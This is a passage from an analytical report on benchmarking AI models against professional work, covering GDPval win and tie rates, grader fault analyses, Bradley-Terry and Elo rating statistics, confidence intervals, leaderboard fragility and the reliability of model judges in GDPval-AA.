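By subtraction, GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of its comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. It won far more often than it lost, which supports the claim of expert-level work on tasks of this kind. But it produced the better deliverable only half the time, which readers can easily miss because the headline figure of 70.9% includes ties. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the "no ties" row, but the figures are within a point of those obtained by counting each tie as half a win.

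People often treat a score of 50% as parity with professionals, which is correct if each tie counts as half a win. If ties count as full wins, a model at 50% loses more comparisons than it wins. With as many ties as GPT-5.2 Thinking had, a model would need about 61% wins or ties to win as often as it loses.

The share of ties rose from about 3% for GPT-5 to 21% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Ties should become more common as a model's work gets closer in quality to the human's, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher overall and tied only 14% of the time. The graders may also have used the tie option differently. It is safest to publish wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Epoch AI shows the win rate without ties by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so its chart can differ from OpenAI's headline figure for the same model.

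#### Why the series stops

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists scores on GDPval-AA v2 rather than a win rate against professionals. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs this version of the test, using a model instead of experts as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,747.8, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,759.6.

OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table of results for professional work but no GDPval figure of either kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and GDPval is its own test of such work.

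OpenAI gives no reason for the change. One plausible explanation is that scores were getting too close to the maximum to show much further improvement. A model with 85% wins or ties loses only 15% of its comparisons, and given how much experts disagree, some of those losses will reflect graders' taste. Human grading is also slow and expensive for a company that releases a new model every few months.

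Patwardhan and colleagues had foreseen that scores could run out of room to rise. They argued that a win rate has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human deliverables with work by stronger models. That would still distinguish the newest models from one another, but it would no longer show how they compare with people. OpenAI's latest figures for that comparison date from April 2026, and OpenAI did not name the graders.

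### What the graders' reasons show

Patwardhan and colleagues read the graders' written reasons and found that most were about whether the model followed the instructions, whether its facts were right, or how the files looked. They then had an AI model sort the reasons graders gave about four of the models into more specific faults. The table shows each fault as a share of all samples.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
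|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Leaves out a requested deliverable | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Leaves out required content | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Leaves out required visuals | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Delivers the wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Provides unusable files | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

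The models differ most clearly in how well they follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. The four rows on missing or wrong output add up to about 23% for Gemini and the same for Grok, compared with 10% for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude, though a deliverable with two faults may count twice. A missing spreadsheet is about as objective a fault as a grader can find, so at least this part of the ranking doesn't depend on the grader's taste.

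Factual errors are rare in the table, but it counts only the errors that graders noticed and mentioned. A grader who prefers the human's memo because the model's memo lacks a recommendation may never check the model's figures. The low numbers therefore don't establish that the models' work is accurate, and an organisation that needs to know would need to check the facts separately.

The faults also explain only a minority of the losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the faults add up to only 18% of samples. In most of the remaining losses, graders apparently had a general preference for the human's work or gave reasons that didn't fit any of the listed faults. Pairwise comparison picks up such preferences well, but developers can learn little from them about what to fix.

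According to Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude stood out for its document formatting and slide layouts, and GPT-5 for following instructions. The table fits the claim about Claude, whose work had broken formatting half as often as GPT-5's. The claim about GPT-5 is less clear, because it left out whole deliverables slightly less often than Claude but more often had missing content, missing visuals and wrong formats.

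The results by type of file show a similar split. Claude had the highest win rate for PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other kind of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so some of the gap may reflect the subject matter rather than the appearance or substance of the models' work.

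### How much effort and checking added

OpenAI also tested whether its models could do better without new training. Raising the reasoning effort through the low, medium and high settings increased the win rate by as much as 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. These gains are larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in a typical ranking, so a score is incomplete without its effort setting.

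Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, and OpenAI wrote a long general prompt to prevent them. The prompt told the model to:

- avoid emojis, unusual bullet points and a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers;
- make charts large enough to read, and use fonts that are available on all systems;
- convert every page or slide to an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read;
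- compare the finished work with the instructions, open every file to make sure it worked, and repeat the checks after any correction.

None of this was specific to any one task, and a manager might say much the same to a new employee who keeps sending out untidy documents.

The black squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model looked at images of its own work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

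The prompt may not account for all of the 5-point gain. OpenAI also let the model fetch material from the web and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. Without testing each change separately, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from tidier files, extra attempts or web access.

Both experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may check their work without being told to. But the practical lesson probably still holds. An organisation that compares models should give them all the same checking instructions, or it may buy the one that had the better prompt. If it plans to write such a prompt for its staff, it should test the models with that prompt.

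### Is good presentation a bias or part of the job?

The 5-point gain makes it less clear what GDPval measures. The prompt added nothing to GPT-5's knowledge of accounting or nursing, so experts in such fields may have preferred its work partly because it looked better.

There is a good case for counting this as real improvement. The concierge task requires a professionally branded document that is easy to follow, so a plain page of correct steps would not meet the client's request. A slide with its last line cut off is missing information, and a confusing spreadsheet is hard to check. People pay professionals for work they can use or pass on, so a grader who ignored presentation would be applying a standard that employers don't use.

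The case against is that graders see layout at once but find a wrong formula only if they check it. A polished report may lead them to trust its numbers too much. OpenAI quotes a judge who thought one GPT-5.2 deliverable looked like the work of a professional company and praised its layout, but added that there were "still" minor errors to correct. If the judge had missed those errors, the verdict would have been just as favourable, and the win rate would not show that they had been missed.

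Appearance can decide which model's work raters prefer. In a separate test of presentations, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slides to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, which OpenAI attributed to better aesthetics, more visual variety and more effective use of generated images. These qualities improve a slide deck, but they have little to do with whether its argument is sound.

Presentation seems to have had a moderate effect on GDPval's results. Removing a defect from more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, along with several other changes, gained it 5 points but left it well short of the human professionals. If graders had cared mostly about polish, the gain should have been larger. Presentation may still have affected the order of the leading models, since Claude's overall lead came from formatted files and GPT-5 did better on plain text.

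Whether graders should count presentation depends on how likely the next reader is to catch a mistake. An editor will see most of what matters in a sales brochure, so an overall preference is a sensible measure. In a dosage table or a tax calculation, an attractive layout can make a hidden error more likely to go unnoticed, so graders should credit good formatting only after the content has passed a separate check.

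An evaluator can separate correctness from presentation by asking graders two questions about each pair of deliverables: which is more correct and complete, and which they would rather send to the client. Graders should answer the first question first, preferably after checking a few figures against the reference files. If the two answers nearly always match, an overall preference is enough. If a model does well only on the second question, its lead comes from presentation, and the buyer can decide how much that matters.

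## Turning verdicts into a ranking

On each task, GDPval compares every model's work with the same human deliverable, rather than with another model's work. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, compares models with each other. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model.

A win rate against people is easier to interpret, and adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged. It also costs less, because comparing 20 models with a common opponent takes 20 sets of comparisons, while comparing every pair of models takes 190.

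However, scoring models against professionals compares the models with one another only indirectly. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 60% against professionals and GPT-5.2 Pro about 67%, but those figures don't show how often Pro would beat Thinking. Direct comparisons would show this, and they remain useful when nearly every model beats the human. But the resulting ratings only place models relative to one another, so a group of excellent models and a group of useless ones could have identical ratings. An evaluator who needs both kinds of information can include the human deliverable as another competitor.

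### From strengths to Elo ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength, π, and assumes that two competitors share their wins in proportion to their strengths:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths, π_A/π_B. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, the odds are three to one, and A should win three-quarters of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It differs from Thurstone's law mainly in using a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

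Elo ratings express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, with R = 400 × log₁₀(π). Each strength is then 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by 10^(R_A/400) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

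Small gaps therefore mean little. Claude Fable 5's 12-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA corresponds to a win rate of less than 52%.

Adding 100 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. One option is an anchor, a competitor whose rating stays fixed. Chatbot Arena anchored its scale by setting the model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of how well models reconstruct document pages, instead sets the average rating to zero. A negative score there means the model is below average for that group, not that it failed. Ratings from two leaderboards aren't comparable unless both use the same anchor and similar tasks and judges.

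To fit the model, a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. At the best fit, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The chess version of Elo instead updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins once. A finishes at 998.5 if it won the first game and 1,001.5 if it won the second. Giving the later game more weight makes sense for chess players, whose form changes, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't get better or worse between votes. *am-ELO* (2025) criticises the step-by-step method for this reason, and *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, fits all its votes at once.

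### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. The usual solution is to give each side half a win. *SciArena* does this by entering every vote twice and splitting the two copies of each tie between the competitors. Evaluators can also leave ties out, and the choice makes a difference. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, tied about a fifth of its GDPval comparisons. Treating the human professionals as a single opponent, its lead over them would be:

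- 73 points if a tie counts as half a win;
- 93 points if the evaluator drops the ties;
- 155 points if a tie counts as a win, as in OpenAI's headline figure.

More elaborate models predict ties as well as wins. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when the difference between two competitors falls below some threshold. The Davidson model gives ties a share of the outcomes that depends on both strengths, with ν setting how common they are:

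P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

In both models, ties become more likely as the competitors get closer in strength. Ameli and colleagues found that both models predicted ties in Chatbot Arena data with errors of more than 10%. Their version lets the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair, which reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

Ties may not mean that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% were ties. Models with similar ratings tied barely more often than models with very different ratings. Ties were 37% more likely on requests that an AI model had rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating ratings made predictions of later votes slightly more accurate. With a Bradley-Terry update, for example, accuracy rose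 from 46.3% to 47.3% on one dataset.

That gain is small, and GDPval's ties come from experts judging much longer work, so it isn't a good reason to discard them. But two models that tie on an easy order form could still differ a lot on a hard one. An evaluator should check whether ties cluster on a few tasks before treating them as evidence of equal ability.

### When one number per model is not enough

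Suppose graders prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons and B to C in 70%, which are odds of 7 to 3 each time. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. On the Elo scale, a 70% preference rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so A leads C by 294.

If the graders compare A and C directly, they may prefer A only 60% of the time. Perhaps A has the best layout and C has the most accurate figures, with B between them on both. A is slightly less accurate than B, so most graders miss the difference and choose the better layout. The same happens between B and C. The accuracy gap between A and C is wide enough for many graders to notice, so A loses votes.

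With 100 comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting ratings put A 72 points above B and B 72 points above C.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% |
| A beats C | 60% | 70% |

The ranking is reasonable, but every predicted win rate is wrong by ten percentage points. The ratings also depend on how often graders compare each pair, even when the models and the graders' tastes stay the same. If graders compare A and C 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times, A's lead over C shrinks from 145 rating points to 81. If they never compare A and C, the lead is 294.

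This example breaks a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 70%. If A's win rate against C fell below 50%, the preferences would be intransitive: they would form a cycle, and no set of ratings could put all three pairs in the right order.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn that cycles can bias Bradley-Terry rankings. One alternative they discuss is the Borda score, a competitor's average win rate against all the others. In the example, A scores 65%, B 50% and C 35%. Calculating these scores requires no assumption about how strengths combine, but the results depend on which opponents are included. A buyer choosing between A and C should use the direct result, 60%, instead of the Bradley-Terry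 or Borda scores.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such inconsistencies in AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model compares every competitor with the same baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts on three models were intransitive for 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were close in quality. With a weaker judge, the rates were 21–23%. Averaged over all the instructions, the preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, but the win rates were inconsistent enough that changing the baseline changed the ranking.

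Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose modestly, from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose matching a new model with opponents near its estimated level, which reduces the match-ups needed to add a model to a leaderboard of 20 from 19 to five.

These verdicts came from AI models, and experts may be either more or less consistent, although *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that human preferences can be intransitive too. The finding also applies to GDPval, because it uses human deliverables as its fixed baseline. If professionals with different strengths and weaknesses had produced those deliverables, models that scored close together might have ranked in a different order.

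### How uncertain is a win rate?

Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% comes from 1,980 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the score's standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 1.1 percentage points. But the nine verdicts on each task share a request, files and human deliverable, so they contain less information than nine verdicts on different tasks.

For T tasks with n verdicts each, the standard error of a win rate p is approximately

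SE = √( p(1 − p)/(T × n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

Here ρ is the average correlation between two verdicts on the same task. The verdicts are independent when ρ is 0, and the other eight only repeat the first when ρ is 1. The table gives the standard error in percentage points at a win rate of 50%, where it is largest.

| Correlation within a task | Whole gold subset, 220 tasks | One occupation, 5 tasks |
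|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 22.4 |

GDPval's agreement figure gives a rough idea of the true correlation. With ties excluded and a win rate near 50%, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between two graders' verdicts on the same deliverable. Verdicts on different deliverables for the same task are presumably less correlated. If their correlation is between 0 and 0.4, the standard error is 1.5 to 2.3 points for the whole subset and 10 to 15 points for one occupation.

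A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Claude's lead of 8.6 points over GPT-5 in the first round is therefore probably real for tasks of this kind. But in a single occupation, chance could easily produce a 20-point difference between two equally good models, so GDPval's chart of win rates by occupation can't reliably show which model a nurse or an accountant should choose.

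The simplest way to calculate the error is to average the verdicts on each task and treat each average as one observation. Suppose an occupation has five tasks with nine comparisons each, and a model wins 8, 7, 5, 2 and 1 of them. Its win rate is 51%. The five averages have a standard deviation of 34 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 15 points. Treating the 45 verdicts as independent would give 7.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make the same correction and also work when tasks have different numbers of verdicts.

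With five tasks, even the corrected figure is unreliable, because five averages give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary. The usual small-sample adjustment widens the 95% interval in this example to 9%–93%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation below a few hundred data points and favours a Bayesian model in which performance varies from task to task. That model gives a more realistic interval, but it can't make up for having so few tasks. With a correlation of 0.25, the 30 tasks per occupation in GDPval's full set would reduce the standard error to about 5 points, while extra graders on the same five tasks would help much less.

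Patwardhan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their agreement rates by repeatedly resampling the grades for each deliverable while keeping the deliverables fixed. The intervals show how much the rates might change with different graders. They don't account for the choice of tasks, which matters more to someone whose work differs from the tasks in the test.

When two models did the same tasks, it's better to take the difference between their scores on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. A weak human deliverable raises both scores, and subtraction removes much of that shared effect. Ranking seven models involves comparing 21 pairs, and even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, tests every pair and corrects for the number of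 tests.

Fitted ratings need intervals too, and *AmbiHTMLBench* shows how to calculate them when several comparisons share a page:

1. Draw 1,113 pages at random from the test's 1,113, allowing repeats.
2. Include every comparison that belongs to each page drawn.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model again and record each model's rating and rank.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

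This method is called a bootstrap. For professional work, the evaluator would draw whole tasks instead of pages.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

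Both were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets a lot of weight. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% pulls a model's rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equally rated model.

On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions explain the difference. That is plausible, but MT-bench also had only six models, and they found that rankings are more fragile when ratings are close. The two-vote result means that first place was practically a tie, but not that losing two random votes would change the leader, because their search deliberately picks the most damaging votes.

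*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to reversing and adding votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. The paper also applied a stricter standard, counting two models as having changed places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this standard took about 13 times as many changes on average across seven datasets. Random changes had almost no effect on the overall order.

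Which models are compared can affect a ranking more than individual votes do. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one by ten places. Models that had met many opponents had the most influence. Retiring an old model from a leaderboard can therefore reorder the others without any new votes, although removing a model from MT-bench did not change the ranking.

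Adding near-copies of a model can also change the ranking. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and people tend to notice only the developer's best result. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five near-copies instead of one, its chance rises to 36%.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. The simulations treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Adding one copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The first-placed model was rated only 56 points above the 20th, or about three points per place, and would beat it only 58% of the time. A developer that releases several similar versions without bad intentions gets the same extra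 chances.

Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model can then receive a higher score than one its developer placed above it. The developer must rank two copies of a model before seeing the votes, so the second copy no longer offers an extra chance at a good result. In the simulations, this removed most of the advantage. But a developer might rank its models dishonestly, for example by putting a weaker open model first to protect its place on a separate leaderboard for open models. One variant ignores the developer's order when the votes clearly separate two models.

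Repeated tasks raise a similar problem. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) started with 500 prompts and added copies of those on which the leading model did badly. After 250 additions, that model had fallen well down the Elo ranking. They propose ratings based on game theory, which exact duplicates do not change. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests giving each additional similar comparison less weight in a Bradley-Terry fit.

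Such corrections suit a public site where anyone can submit a request, but are less useful to an employer. If half of a firm's work consists of similar letters, those letters should make up about half of its test, and a method that discounts them would misrepresent the firm's work.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking judges how confident they are, using prompts that separate the models, and checking the quality of the judgments. For a test of professional work, these steps are more useful than a more complicated rating formula. None of the fragility studies suggests that a model 200 points ahead is likely to be worse, but they do show that the order of neighbouring models often means nothing. A leaderboard should therefore publish a range of ranks for each model or let models share a place.

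### What a published ranking must state

*ProReviewer* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, includes a note that makes its ranking table easy to interpret. Ties count as half a win, a 400-point gap means about ten times the strength, ratings centre on 1,000, and the intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap resamples. The system TreeReview ranks first for how verifiable its reviews are, with 1,158 points to ProReviewer's 1,149. But TreeReview's interval runs from 1,055 to 1,261, so its first place is not evidence that it is better.

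Readers of a ranking of professional work need:

- **The comparisons:** who judged them, how many tasks there were, and how often each pair of competitors met.
- **The raw results:** wins, ties and losses for every pair, so that readers can look up the two models they are choosing between and see where the fitted ratings predict badly.
- **The scale:** the tie rule, the anchor and its rating, and how many points correspond to odds of ten to one.
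- **The uncertainty:** intervals for ratings and ranks, calculated by resampling whole tasks.
- **The competitors:** the exact version of each model, which ones are near-copies, and whether the order changes when the evaluator leaves one out.

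## Using AI models as judges: OpenAI's automated grader and GDPval-AA

Ranking AI models on professional work takes thousands of judgments, and experts make them slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's first review of a GDPval task costs an average of $86 in wages. AI models are much faster and cheaper, so OpenAI built a model judge to stand in for its experts, and Artificial Analysis rates models on GDPval's public tasks without expert graders.

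### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI built its grader on GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort. The grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric for the task, and picks the better deliverable. The rubric lists what matters in the task, which an experienced nurse or accountant would already know. It isn't used to calculate a score.

Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the task's occupation reviewed each one. An AI model then suggested refinements, and an expert rubric writer checked every revision. An organisation that copies this approach saves money on grading but still has to pay experts to write a rubric for every task.

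OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 gold tasks because the grader often failed on them or was less likely to grade them reliably. The grader has no internet access, so it can't grade a task that involves finding and downloading music online. It runs only Python, which rules out three software development tasks in other languages. It also has trouble transcribing speech and recognising other sounds. Finally, it lacks some of the fonts used in the human deliverables, so a professional's document may render with the wrong layout. This could also count against the human in some of the remaining 208 tasks.

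### How close the grader came to the experts

Over three runs, the grader agreed with individual experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Neither figure includes the 12 excluded tasks.

The five-point difference is larger after correcting for chance. If chance agreement is about 59%, the grader covered 16% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 29% for the experts. If chance agreement is 50%, the figures are 31% and 42%. On either assumption, the grader's agreement beyond chance was at least a quarter lower than the experts'.

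A grader could also score higher than 70.8%. Suppose 80% of experts would prefer the model's version of a particular memo. Two experts chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority verdict would agree with 80% of experts. Leaving ties aside, such a grader would have scored between 71% and 82% on GDPval, so there was more room for improvement than the comparison with 70.8% suggests.

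The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that AI models often favour their own output. Strong work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, which lowers agreement whoever the judge is. That can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with each other when judging models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test.

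An agreement rate can't show which way a judge is biased, because it counts wrong verdicts for and against a model equally. The direction matters for a ranking because a consistent preference for one company's style doesn't cancel out the way random errors do.

An evaluator can check for this by having experts and the model judge decide the same comparisons, then measuring the difference between the win rates they give each model. If they judge 200 comparisons for each model, each on a different task, and disagree on 30%, that difference has a standard error of about four percentage points. This is small enough to detect a bias of eight points or more, but the check takes more than 200 hours of expert time per model.

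### GDPval-AA and its changing scale

GDPval-AA uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but compares the models with one another. Artificial Analysis introduced it in January 2026 as part of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on several tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described the change as a move towards work that people are paid to do. At first, a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the deliverables, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*.

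In the current version, which Artificial Analysis describes in its methodology, a rating comes about as follows:

1. The model receives the request and the reference files in Stirrup, an open-source agent harness. It can run code, search the web, read web pages and, if it handles images, view them.
2. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and any tool calls in it. It then submits its files or gives up and states a reason.
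3. The evaluation pairs its deliverable with another model's for the same task. Early pairings are spread evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones favour opponents with similar ratings, because those verdicts carry more information.
4. One of three judge models receives the request, the reference files and the two submissions, labelled A and B at random. It decides which better responds to the task.
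5. Artificial Analysis fits ratings to all the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win.

The three judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. They receive documents as both text and images. Gemini always judges tasks with audio or video, which it can process directly. Each model being evaluated does each task once, whereas OpenAI collected three attempts.

In one task, a touring band's sound technician must draw a one-page plan of the stage, with the drummer's monitor speaker at about the ten o'clock position and all the monitors numbered counterclockwise from stage right. The judge has to read two of these diagrams accurately to compare them, and a judge that can't do so may pick the tidier page.

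The judges, the turn limit and the anchor have all changed since January:

| Version | Judges | Turn limit | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | An earlier scale |
| 2, June 2026 | Rotating panel | 250 | Human professionals at 1,000 |
| 2.1, by October 2026 | Rotating panel of three | 250 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 |

Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA can't be compared. In early June, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2 and rated them at 1,638 and 1,531. Both ratings fell by about 250 points, although the models hadn't got worse. The gap between them hardly changed, from 121 points to 107, and Opus's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 went from 67% to 65%.

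Ratings also changed within version 2. Claude Fable 5 had 1,818 points in June but about 1,760 in OpenAI's July announcement of GPT-5.6. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved how it samples comparisons and changed the anchor to make ratings more stable when new models are added.

Version 2.1 then changed the statistical model as well. It uses Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. If p is the Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, and η is the chance that the judge's verdict reflects the true order, then

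P(judge picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

Artificial Analysis estimates η from past verdicts. Suppose η is 0.9 and judges pick A in 80% of comparisons. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would put A 241 points ahead. Crowd-BT attributes some of A's losses to mistakes by the judges, so p is 87.5% and the lead is 338 points. A single surprising loss also lowers A's score less, because it could be the judge's mistake. But η only accounts for random errors. If all the judges share a preference for long reports, Crowd-BT will still give higher scores to models that write them.

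### What a nine-point lead means

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,856. The 95% intervals extend 25 to 27 points either way.

With a nine-point gap, judges would be expected to prefer Claude's deliverable to Muse's in 51.3% of comparisons. Allowing for judge errors, as in the example above, still gives 51%. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −27 to +45 points. The true win rate could therefore be from 46% to 56%, so the order of the two models is almost no help to a buyer choosing between them.

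By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 has no clear lead over any of the next five entries. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, in seventh place with 1,809, is the first entry clearly behind it. Effort settings affect scores by more than many of the gaps between companies. Opus 5.5 scores 30 points lower at the second-highest setting than at the highest, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 points lower.

Even these intervals may be too narrow if the calculation doesn't group verdicts by task. Artificial Analysis uses a sandwich estimator, which remains valid when the statistical model doesn't fit perfectly but doesn't do this grouping by itself.

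The ratings are anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1,600. The leader's rating implies that it should beat that model in 82% of comparisons, but readers can no longer infer from the scale how the leader compares with a human professional.

### Does GPT-5.5 beat professionals 95% of the time?

Version 2 made it possible to compare models with human professionals, who are rated 1,000. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,531 implies odds of about 21 to one, so judges should prefer its work about 95% of the time. OpenAI's announcement reported that the same model won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, so it lost about 15%, while the rating implies it should lose less than 5%.

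Counting each tie as half a win makes the discrepancy larger. A score of 84.9% corresponds to a lead of 300 points even when every tie counts as a full win. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, as they were for GPT-5.2 Thinking, counting them as half wins would reduce the lead to about 185 points, far below 531.

One possible cause is that a rating is inferred from many matches, most of them against other models. In the current version, later pairings favour opponents of similar strength, and GPT-5.5 was far above the human level. If version 2 worked the same way, relatively few of its verdicts would have compared GPT-5.5 directly with a professional. The rest of the gap would come from chains of comparisons, in which GPT-5.5 beat a weaker model that beat a still weaker one. Because the odds multiply at each step, four steps with a 70% win rate imply an overall win rate above 95%, whatever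 a direct comparison would show.

Disagreement among experts could also explain much of the difference. Leaving ties aside, experts would agree 70.8% of the time if each picked the worse deliverable in about 18% of comparisons. A model whose work was better 95% of the time would then win only 79% of expert verdicts, and a model whose work was always better would win 82%. This estimate probably overstates the errors, since experts agree more when one deliverable is clearly worse. Still, a panel of model judges that chose consistently could produce a much higher win rate than experts looking at the same files.

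Those consistent preferences may also differ from the experts'. Model judges could favour prose and layout typical of AI models, and OpenAI's grader shows that they may not see a human's document as its author intended. The two evaluations also ran GPT-5.5 in different software. Artificial Analysis used Stirrup, with the model at its highest effort setting, while OpenAI used its own setup.

OpenAI's 84.9% is the better estimate of how often GPT-5.5's work would beat a professional's because it comes from direct comparisons with professionals' work, although OpenAI doesn't name the graders. The rating of 1,531 is useful for comparing GPT-5.5 with other models. The human anchor looks even less credible at higher ratings. Claude Fable 5's 1,818 points implied that it would beat a professional 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how often GDPval's experts disagreed.

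### Do model judges reward correct work?

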